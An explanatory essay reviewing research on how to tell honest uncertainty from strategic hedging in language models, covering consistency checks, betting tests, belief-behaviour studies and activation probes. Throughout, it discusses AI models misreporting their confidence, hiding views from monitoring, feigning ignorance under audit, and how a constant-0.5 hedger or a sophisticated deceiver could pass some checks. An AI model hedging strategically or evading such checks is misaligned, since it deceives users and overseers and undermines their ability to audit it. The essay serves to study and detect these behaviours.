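# Telling honest uncertainty apart from strategic hedging in language model outputs

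## What a hedge is and why its cause is hard to see

Assistants built on language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, often respond to a question without committing to an answer. A hedge is a response of this kind: "I don't know", a vague statement that leans neither way, or a probability near the middle of the scale. Two models can give the same hedge, one because it has no answer worth offering and the other because it has an answer but withholds it because that is safer. These causes are hardest to tell apart when the only methods available are label-free, meaning that they use no correct answers or later outcomes.

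Suppose a user gives a model a company's accounts and asks whether the company will default on its debts within two years. The model replies that it is hard to say and could go either way. This may be honest uncertainty, where the model has low confidence in every answer and reports that accurately. It may be strategic hedging, where the model puts the chance of default at, say, 90% but expresses less confidence because a definite answer risks a penalty or a check it could fail. Or it may be habitual hedging, a way of answering such questions that the model learned in training and uses regardless of its confidence or the stakes.

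The three are hard to tell apart in real cases. When users ask Anthropic's recent Claude models whether they are conscious, the models tend to reply that they honestly don't know, whereas GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro simply say no. The forum post *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* collects these replies and quotes the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, to trace phrases such as "I genuinely don't know what I am" back to the training data. The phrases often traced back to material meant to shape the model's character, particularly material about uncertainty over its own consciousness. The card describes the model's tendency to use such phrases as excessive and sometimes "overly performative".

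That is decent evidence of habit, but it doesn't exclude honest uncertainty, since a model could use a trained phrase to express uncertainty it really has. The post also relays another Claude model's suggestion that a noncommittal stance might hide a model's real views from monitoring, which would make the same sentence strategic. The post offers no test of this, and nothing in the replies indicates how to test it.

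Hedged wording is generally a weak sign that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedged without being asked to express doubt. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. As a way of sorting right answers from wrong ones, hedging reached an AUROC of 0.56. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly picked right answer above a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to questions that lacked a necessary detail and 22.3% of their wrong answers to fully specified questions, a difference that chance could explain.

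Error is an imperfect measure of doubt, though, because a model can be honestly confident and wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model's wording with how much its answers vary. If a model names a different film director each time it gets the question, a faithful answer should express doubt. On the paper's scale, 1 means that wording and variability match and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. Three small open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt. When the prompt asked for expressions of uncertainty, the scores rose only to between 0.55 and 0.59, so even requested hedges were only weakly related to how much the answers varied. Fine-tuning on suitably hedged examples raised the best score to 0.79, which suggests that the models had usable information about their uncertainty.

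Definitions based on wording have the same problem. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and instructs it to look for "strategic vagueness". The listed signs include weasel words, qualifiers such as "possibly" that insinuate an idea without committing to it, and gaps that users fill in for themselves. The judge sees only the prompt and the response, and an honestly unsure model would also say "possibly".

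### Caution and misreport

For strategic hedging, the important distinction is between declining to answer and misdescribing one's own belief. Suppose a model puts the chance of a default at 70%. If it gives that estimate but declines to make a prediction based on it, it is being cautious. If it replies that it has no idea, or that the chance is 50%, its report is false, even if it has good reasons to be cautious.

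Anthropic draws much the same line in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. Claude may keep its opinions to itself, but it should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice". Claude may also decline a task without giving its reasons, as long as it makes clear that it is declining, but it should not hand over worse work while implying that this is its best. These are Anthropic's aims for Claude and are not evidence of how Claude behaves.

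"I don't know" can mean "I'm not confident enough to commit to an answer" or "I lean neither way". A model that is 70% confident in an answer can truthfully say the first but not the second. Telling caution from misreporting therefore requires asking what the model believes separately from whether it would commit to an answer.

Tests of honesty do not always separate a model that doesn't know from one that withholds what it knows. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressures a model to lie and uses several further prompts to find out what it believes. It then sorts the results into honest replies, lies, and a middle group in which the model evades, refuses or has no belief. Keeping evasion apart from lying is reasonable for a test of lying, but the middle group includes both kinds of model. The benchmark also records "no belief" when the answers to the belief prompts show no knowledge or contradict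 one another, so a model that hedged on those prompts as well would presumably be put in that group whatever it believed. The stakes are highest when a model has harmful knowledge and feigns ignorance of it under audit, which is the case that worries Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) in *Seamless Deception*.

### Confidence and threshold

Research on how people and animals judge their own decisions splits the process into two stages, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to language models. The model first forms a confidence *c*, its estimate of the probability that its best answer is right. It then commits to that answer only if *c* is above a threshold *T*. Near the threshold a model sometimes answers and sometimes declines, so the paper defines *T* as the confidence at which the two are equally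 likely. The paper's abstention experiments support this account of what the tested models compute, but the account leaves open how the network computes it.

A simple calculation gives the threshold that a payoff-maximising model would use. Let a correct commitment gain *G*, let a caught error cost *L*, and let a hedge earn nothing. If every error gets caught, committing at confidence *c* earns on average

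*cG* − (1 − *c*)*L*,

which is more than zero when

*c* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

With *L* = 3 and *G* = 1, the threshold is 0.75. A model at 70% would lose 0.2 on average by committing (0.7 − 0.9), and a model at 80% would gain 0.2 (0.8 − 0.6). The threshold also depends on the chance that an error is detected. If a checker catches one error in three and the other errors carry no penalty, the average penalty for an error drops from 3 to 1 and the threshold drops to 0.5.

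*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches the same rule by starting with the threshold. It proposes that test-setters pick a threshold *t*, state it in the instructions, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 at 0.9. Most benchmarks deduct nothing for a mistake, so the threshold is zero and a guess is always at least as good as a hedge. Of ten popular benchmarks that the paper surveyed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Ordinary test scores therefore encourage models to bluff, and an incentive to hedge has to come from elsewhere, such as training that punishes contradictions or controversial opinions.

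A hedge shows only that the model's confidence *c* was below its threshold *T*. A model answers "hard to say" at a confidence of 0.3 if the threshold is 0.5, and at 0.9 if the threshold is 0.95. A tester who knew *T* would at least have an upper limit on *c*, which is one reason to state the threshold in the prompt. But a model may not apply the threshold it is given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt, and notes that an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed to make models behave differently for different targets.

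High confidence thresholds also make honest models withhold many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical of published results. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers. An honest model with a strict threshold and only a moderate ability to tell when it is right would therefore hedge on many correct answers, so finding a correct answer behind a hedge is not enough to show that the hedge is strategic.

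### Consistency checks and the model that always answers 0.5

Many questions have no known right answers to check a model against, because the outcome may be years away or the model may be better at the task than any available grader. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing models in these cases by comparing their answers with one another, since a person can often see how two answers must relate without being able to grade either. For example, no human can grade how Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, evaluates each position, but a novice can see that mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%.

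A consistency check asks a model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then tests whether the model's answers are related in that way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though it doesn't show which. The method is part of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise models on tasks where people cannot reliably judge the output. Fluri and colleagues also hoped that such checks could help detect lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth.

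Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into ten checks for probability forecasts. They scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gave both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election, a trader could bet against both and profit whoever won.

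A model that answers 0.5 to every question would pass seven of the ten conditions in this battery. Paleka and colleagues mention that it would pass negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. Substituting 0.5 into the other seven conditions shows that it would pass four and fail three. In the table, F(P) is the probability the model gives to claim P.

| Check | What must hold | With 0.5 everywhere | Result |
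|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | pass |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 0.5 = 0.5 | pass |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | pass |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 1 = 1 | pass |
| And | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | pass |
| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | pass |
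| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × F(not Q) | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 | pass |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.5 against 1 | fail |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.25 against 0.5 | fail |
| Double conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.125 against 0.5 | fail |

The "but" failure is easiest to see with three options, exactly one of which must come true: the company defaults in the first year, defaults in the second, or does not default within two years. Giving each a probability of 0.5 makes the total 1.5, when it should be 1.

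Milder hedges can also pass some consistency checks. Suppose a model moves every probability halfway towards 0.5, so that it reports a belief of 0.9 as 0.7 and a belief of 0.1 as 0.3. If its real beliefs are consistent, its reports still pass the negation, paraphrase and and/or checks exactly. However, it would report beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three outcomes for the company as 0.55, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.25 rather than 1.

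This makes it harder to catch lies with consistency checks. Telling the truth consistently may be easier than lying consistently, but repeating one number is even easier. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing the checks does not mean a model has no faults. Paleka and colleagues add that a model trained on the checks could learn to score well on them without forecasting any better.

Their results also suggest which checks to rely on. Across the forecasters they tested, violations of the conditional check went along with worse accuracy (correlations of 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions built from news articles). For negation the figures were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions forecasters with more violations tended to be more accurate. The two conditional checks, both of which the always-0.5 model fails, were the best guides to accuracy overall. However, the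 "and" check, which the always-0.5 model passes, also did fairly well, and the set of forecasters was small. The models of that time also didn't seem to hedge in a disciplined way. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, broke the negation check on 58% of the question pairs from prediction sites. If a model never broke the negation check but gave exclusive options probabilities that summed to well above 1, that would be a reason to suspect hedging of some kind.

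### Four readings of confidence

So far *c* has figured as a number that someone could simply look up. Researchers have four ways of estimating it.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words or as a number. Kumaran and colleagues show the model its own answer and have it pick one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Token probability is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to an answer. In a multiple-choice test, one can read this probability for each option at the point where the model must answer. Agreement among samples is measured by asking the model the same question many times. Eikema and colleagues draw ten responses per question and calculate the share that does not contradict the answer being assessed. A probe is a small classifier or regression that estimates a quantity from the model's internal activations, which are the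 numbers the network computes while producing its output.

The usual standard for any of these is calibration, which means that claims held at 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining on text and less so after reinforcement learning.

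Calibration is of limited use against hedging. Measuring it requires correct answers, which are missing in the cases at issue. A model can also easily be calibrated without being informative. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The always-0.5 model is also perfectly calibrated if the test pairs every claim with its negation, because exactly half of those claims are true. Yona and colleagues argue instead for faithful uncertainty, which requires the model's words to match its own uncertainty about each particular answer. "I am uncertain" should then mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. Checking this doesn't require correct answers, but it does require a second measure of confidence to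 compare with the stated one, and some reason to trust the second measure more.

There are four main views about how to tell a strategic hedge from honest uncertainty. The first is that choices and bets reveal belief, so a tester should give more weight to what a model does when something depends on its answer than to the doubt it expresses. The second is that a model's internal states reveal its confidence, whatever it says. The third is that a tester can look at when the model hedges, without measuring its confidence, because strategic hedges appear only where a definite answer could be checked and found wrong. The fourth, sceptical view is that behaviour alone cannot show whether a hedge is strategic, because an honest model with a different combination of confidence and threshold could have given the same replies.

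## The view that choices and bets reveal what a model believes

On the view that choices reveal belief, a belief is whatever best predicts what an agent will do. If a model reports a 50% chance that a company will default, but makes every decision about the company as though the chance were 95%, then it believes 95% and its report is false. Identifying beliefs this way requires no access to the network's internals and no assumption about whether models are conscious. Wilder argues in *do LLMs have beliefs?* that beliefs should make an agent's behavior coherent, so that someone who knows what it believes and wants can work out what it will try to do next. If an agent's response to one situation gives no clue to its response to another, there is no point in crediting it with beliefs.

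Wilder, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, also requires the prediction to work by treating the system as at least roughly rational, meaning that it believes what it should given its information and acts on those beliefs. Predictability alone is not enough, since a clock is predictable but has no beliefs. Without a standard of rationality, any behaviour would fit some strange enough combination of beliefs and desires. For example, a model that refuses to lend to the company may think default is likely, or may just dislike lending.

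In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the lowest odds at which they would bet, but warned that some people are eager or reluctant to bet for reasons other than their beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that if an agent's preferences among actions are consistent enough, it must choose as if it were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Holders of this view call that distribution the agent's belief, even if the agent says it believes something else.

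### A bet at four to one

Suppose the model has put the chance of default at 50%. In a new conversation, the tester offers it a bet that gains 1 point if the company defaults and loses 4 points if it does not. Declining earns nothing. By the threshold rule for hedging, accepting gains points on average only if the model's real probability of default is above 80%. At 50% the model would lose 1.5 points on average, and at 95% it would gain 0.75. So if the model accepts and points matter to it, it does not believe the chance is 50%.

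An accepted bet puts a lower limit on a model's confidence, whereas a hedge gives at best an upper limit. Offering bets at different odds narrows the range. If the model accepts a bet that risks 4 points to gain 1 but declines one that risks 19 points to gain 1, the probability it assigns to its answer lies between 80% and 95%.

Attitudes to risk complicate this. A risk-averse model will refuse some bets that its beliefs favour, so a refusal is weak evidence of low confidence, but an acceptance is still good evidence of high confidence. Acceptance is weaker evidence if the model is risk-seeking or tends to say yes. The tester can check for this by also offering the mirror-image bet, which gains 1 point if the company survives and loses 4 if it defaults. A model that believes default is 50% likely would value the two bets equally, so a bias towards accepting would lead it to accept both. If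 it accepts only the bet on default, it considers default more likely than survival.

### Testing stated beliefs without knowing what the model wants

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, designed tests that do not depend on the model's values. They show the model a case, such as a patient's record, and ask for the probability *p* that the patient has a disease. They then show it the same case in a separate context, without its earlier answer, and ask for a decision. Asking people what they believe can change what they do next, but testers can avoid this with a model by starting a new context.

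The tests compare the model with a nearly rational agent that really believes *p*. This agent need not always take the best action. It picks a set of probabilities *q* over the available actions so as to maximise

(expected utility of *q*, given its belief) − *C*(*q*),

where *C* is a penalty that makes some mixtures of actions costlier than others. One choice of *C* gives an agent that slips more often when two options are close in value. Another gives an agent that weighs gains against the cost of departing from a default policy, much as developers fine-tune language models. The utility can be anything that depends on the action and on whether the patient has the disease, but it may not depend on the other details of the case. Otherwise any behaviour would count as rational, because an agent could simply like doing whatever it did in each case.

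The main test is for sufficiency. Given the stated probability, the decision should add no information about the true outcome, because an agent of this kind uses the details of a case only to form its belief. Suppose a model gives each of 200 companies a 50% chance of default, then treats 100 of them as bad risks and 100 as good ones. If 80 of the bad risks default and only 20 of the good ones do, its decisions contain information that the stated 50% left out. The 50% is still perfectly calibrated, because 100 of the 200 companies defaulted. Yamin and colleagues write that an agent that fails this test must "know more than they say".

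A model that hedged strategically, acting on its real confidence but not reporting it, would fail in this way. So would a model that was merely bad at expressing its confidence as a number, for instance because it rounded heavily.

A further test is for monotonicity. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should move towards actions that are worth more when the disease is present. Let *d*ₐ be the extra value of action *a* when the patient is ill rather than well, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model takes that action at stated probability *p*. For any two stated probabilities *p* < *p*′, the condition is

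Σ *q*ₐ(*p*)*d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′)*d*ₐ.

The testers don't know the values *d*ₐ, so they sort the stated probabilities into five bands and use a computer to search for values that satisfy the condition from each band to the next. The search returns a margin between −1 and 1, which is negative if no values work.

Yamin and colleagues prove in Proposition 5 of the paper that some nearly rational agent that sincerely believed the stated probabilities could have produced the same statements, decisions and outcomes if and only if these two conditions hold. Such data therefore can't be used to test the report any further. Passing means only that the report has not been refuted, and they accept that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass.

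### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real patient data. For the other two, on fever and crying in children, an expert in paediatric medicine built probability models to generate the cases. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions, and the language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

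All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision and calculated how much the squared error fell. The table shows the percentage reduction, which is negative where adding the decision made the prediction worse.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
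|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |

The paper calls the discrepancies small for the strongest models. That description fits fever and diabetes but understates the discrepancy for heart disease, where even GPT-5 at high reasoning left out information that would have cut the error by a tenth. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the failures, so a consistently skewed scale can't fully explain them.

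The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, their choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and in six more the results were consistent with no movement in the wrong direction. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition, by a small margin (−0.011).

The sufficiency test needs the true diagnoses, so it cannot be used for hedges on questions without known answers. The monotonicity test needs only the model's statements and choices, and two other checks in the paper also work without labels. In one, the model gives the probability again after the prompt has told it that squared error will determine its score, a rule that rewards honest reports. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved about as much as they did when the original question was repeated, while Llama's moved more. The other applies a more general form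 of the expected-evidence check to some further fact about the patient. The models typically did much worse on this check than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and doing well on the decision tests did not guarantee doing well on it.

A model that always answers 0.5 can pass all three label-free tests. Its stated probability never rises, so the monotonicity test doesn't constrain its choices. It can pass the squared-error test by answering 0.5 again, and it passes the expected-evidence check if the further fact has two possible values. Of the paper's tests, only sufficiency could detect such a model.

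A stricter label-free test does detect it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if it allows no Dutch book, which is a set of bets against it that profits whatever happens. They divided a stock's possible next-day return into four bands and asked 15 models for the probabilities of all 14 events that can be built from the bands, such as "one of the middle two". They asked each question in a fresh session, then calculated the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

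A model that always answers 0.5 would give each of the four bands a probability of 50%. A trader could sell it a quarter-unit bet on every band, collect 0.5 and pay out 0.25, for a certain profit of 0.25. The certain profit against the real models ranged from about 0.002 (OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B) to 0.199 (Mistral Small 3.2), so none was quite that incoherent. But a model that gave every band 25% would be just as uninformative and would lose nothing, so the test catches only hedging that makes the probabilities incoherent. It also doesn't test the model's choices, since the tester does all the betting. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherent answers may not correspond to a model's true beliefs. Incoherence is also weak evidence of hedging, because irrelevant details in the prompt could multiply it tenfold.

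### One belief behind sixteen answers

Comparing one stated number with one kind of decision relies heavily on both. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead treat every answer as a noisy sign of a single hidden quantity *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They argue that "belief" is a useful description of what the model has if one number per case can predict many different answers.

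The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models judged whether patients should have a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome.

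Nine models each answered 16 separate prompts about every case. Three of the answers were probability estimates, given as a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 covered four decision problems, each presented in three ways: as an instruction to act above a certain probability, as a penalty for each of the two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, an instruction to act above 20% matches a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1.

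The model for a yes-or-no decision *j* is

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ · logit(*z*), with *β*ⱼ > 0,

where logit(*z*) is the log-odds, log(*z*/(1 − *z*)). The decision tips at the value of *z* whose log-odds are −*α*ⱼ/*β*ⱼ, which is the threshold, and *β*ⱼ sets how sharply it tips. With *α* = 1.1 and *β* = 1, the threshold is about 0.25 and the model says yes 75% of the time at *z* = 0.5. With *α* = 3.3 and *β* = 3 the threshold is the same, but the model says yes 96% of the time at *z* = 0.5. The stated probability follows a beta distribution (a bell or U shape between 0 and 1) whose average is *z*, which ties *z* to the scale on which the model reports. Given *z*, the 16 outputs are independent, so *z* has to account for everything they have in common. Smolin and Wilder fit all this without the true outcomes.

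They then inferred *z* on new cases from the probability reports alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. Concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, was between about 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate in a domain or a way of posing the decision that was not used in the fitting. Allowing two hidden quantities instead of one made almost no difference.

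In the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. If a model hedged by answering 50% to every request for a probability but still decided case by case, its decisions would predict one another, but its stated probabilities would not predict them. A tester could measure that gap without knowing the correct answers, but it would not prove hedging. A model that recommended screening for every older patient, regardless of its estimate of their risk, would also make decisions that agreed with one another and not with its stated probabilities. True outcomes help to rule this out because they show whether the extra agreement among decisions is related to the disease.

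The milder hedge that moves every reported probability halfway towards 50% would be harder to detect. Because Smolin and Wilder use the reports to set the scale of *z*, they could predict the model's decisions about as well as before, and the distortion would appear in the fitted thresholds instead. If a model that hedged this way were told to act above 10%, it would act once its real belief reached 10%, which it would report as 30%, so its fitted threshold would be 30%. An honest model that was reluctant to act could have the same fitted threshold. Instructions with high thresholds would help distinguish the two. With an instructed threshold of 90%, hedging would lower the fitted threshold to 70%, while reluctance would raise it above 90%. The study's instructed thresholds were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, all below 50%, where hedging and reluctance both raise the fitted threshold.

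Weaker models often needed a higher *z* before they would act when the prompt described the action as a bet than when it described the same problem in another way. Misreported probabilities can't explain this difference, because the same reports set the scale for all three descriptions. Smolin and Wilder suggest risk aversion as a possible reason. In these models, a refused bet would make belief look lower than it is. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder show thresholds. Its thresholds were also the closest to the instructed ones.

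A model could state 50% in one context and bet as if it held 80% in another because its reasoning reached different conclusions in the two runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about 30 cases per domain, sampled five stretches of reasoning for each case, and asked for the probability five times after each stretch. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from which stretch of reasoning the model had followed. A tester therefore needs repeated samples of both the statement and the bet before calling the statement false.

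### When bets and statements disagree

Earlier results were much less clear-cut. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence from its stated number and from its token probabilities. Then they showed each model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

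The right side of such a bet depends on the market's price as well as the model's belief. A model that puts an event at 70% should bet against it if the market puts it at 90%. The models seemed able to handle this, since six of the seven always backed the favourable side in a warm-up with a fair coin that the market had mispriced. On the real questions, no model chose the favourable side, judged by its own confidence, more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the unfavourable side more than half the time.

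The market price was new information, and a sensible forecaster would move towards it, but moving part of the way gives no reason to switch sides. Any compromise between 70% and a market price of 40% is still above 40%. Only a model that adopted the market's figure outright would have no favourable side, and its choice would then reveal little.

A holder of the choice view could reply that the bets show the real beliefs and the stated numbers are wrong. The stability of the bets gives this reply some support, since the correlation between the sides that models took under two different betting goals was around 90%. But Pal and colleagues found similar mismatches outside betting. When they gave models a search tool to use only when unsure of an answer, use of the tool was generally only moderately related to low confidence, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure there was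 almost no relation. When users challenged their answers, models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended answers they doubted.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both probably play a part. Their measures of confidence may miss whatever the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence that governs their actions. If the second explanation is right, a bet that contradicts a statement doesn't reveal a hidden belief, because the model has no settled belief. The newer models in Smolin and Wilder's study look more coherent, but the two studies also measure different things. Pal and colleagues treated the stated number as a literal probability, while Smolin and Wilder let each decision have its own threshold, so a model could use the wrong odds and still count as coherent if it used them consistently.

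A model's stated confidence is sometimes clearly a better guide to its beliefs than its choices are. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when mistakes carry a penalty. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering under high penalties and lost far more points than they would have by declining whenever that confidence was too low. When a mistake loses 9 points, answering is worthwhile only with at least 90% confidence, so inferring belief from choice would mean crediting the models with that much confidence even in answers they said they doubted. It seems more likely that they have a strong habit of answering. Habit can therefore distort choices as well as statements, and a tester who trusts bets over statements has to show that the bets respond to the odds.

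In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) used a two-stage abstention test to examine whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of being right. If stated confidence mostly reflects how committed the model is to its answer, according to the title, then we should expect it to match the model's choices, and the match is weaker evidence of a belief about the facts.

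### Belief and action in a game with hidden information

Games seem well suited to comparing belief and action, because a program can record the hidden facts. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, and each player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. On every turn, the model gave its move and a set of probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

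Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model that Joshi studied most closely, made 62 captures while stating more than 50% confidence about the royal piece's location, and one of them was correct. In a separate analysis of 91 captures, 67 were on squares that the model had not listed as candidates. It captured on listed squares about as often as a shuffled comparison would predict (26% against 29%). In one game it put 70% on one square and 20% on another, then captured a piece on a third square, to which it had given no probability, and won because the royal piece was there.

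A capture in chess is a poor bet on where the royal piece is, since a player may capture a knight just to win a knight. The model's move therefore doesn't show that it disbelieved its stated probabilities, as the choice view might suggest. Because a choice can have other sources of value like this, Yamin and colleagues let utility depend only on the action and the unknown state. Joshi also had the model give its probabilities and its move in the same response, so the two answers were not separate.

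Once the game's rules no longer fixed which piece was royal, no predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat assigning equal probabilities to all the opponent's pieces, not even a tracker with full access to the game's internal state. An honest model should therefore have hedged and professed near-total ignorance, but this one often professed confidence. Four other model configurations did better, with between 14% and 50% of their high-confidence captures correct, but on samples of 8 to 24 captures. The results come from a preprint by a single author.

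### Whether a simulated bet costs the model anything

Economists who use bets to measure belief pay their subjects so that those who bet badly lose money. A language model loses nothing when it loses points in a prompt. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet an invented currency, LLMCoin, in fictional prediction markets on maths and logic questions, but concedes that it did very little to convince the models that the currency mattered.

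Yamin and colleagues accept that it is hard to give a model a credible stake in a simulation, so their tests assume no particular utility. A model may care about points, patients, sounding sensible or following instructions. As long as what it cares about depends only on its action and the true state, its decisions should add no information to an honest report and should move in one direction as the reported probability rises. Indifference to points therefore can't explain a failure.

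This reply works for the sufficiency and monotonicity tests, but not for the four-to-one bet, where the 80% figure comes entirely from the points. The best defence of single bets is empirical. If a model made no use of fictional stakes, changing them should not change its choices in any orderly way. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest model's thresholds came close to those implied by the stated payoffs. This is good evidence that the model uses the payoffs, at least in the way a person playing a board game tries to win.

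Bets may also fail to reveal what a strategic hedger believes, because it may be hedging to avoid a consequence that the bet's points don't reflect. It may bet on its real belief and expose the hedge if it treats the bet as a harmless game, but it will decline the bet and keep to its professed 50% if it treats an accepted bet as another claim that someone could check. None of these experiments was designed to give models a reason to hide their confidence, so they don't show which of the two a strategic hedger would do.

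## The view that a model's internal states reveal its confidence

A strategic hedger may hide its confidence in its bets as well as in its words, so proponents of this view examine the model's activations. Training normally rewards and penalises a model only for its words, so there is less pressure on the activations to look right to a checker. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) give the example of agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to one another. Such agents might learn to tell lies that are hard to detect from their messages, yet still represent internally whether they are lying.

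Suppose a model says a company has a 50% chance of default, but its activations represent 90%. A tester who can read them has evidence that the report is false and doesn't need to offer a bet. This requires access to the network, which users of commercial models rarely have. The tester also needs some way to tell which of the network's many thousands of activations represent confidence, and most of the dispute is about this requirement.

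### How a linear probe works

In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each layer of the network holds 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = **w** · **x** + *b*,

where **x** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights and *b* a constant. The function 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2.2 becomes 0.9.

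To train a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the activations from one layer, and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then fits a linear probe, a set of weights that best separates the activations for right answers from those for wrong ones, without changing the model. Researchers usually train probes on many layers, pick the best one using a second set of questions, and report its results on a third. A more flexible classifier might score higher, but it could do so by learning complicated patterns itself. If a linear probe works, the information must lie along a single direction in the activations.

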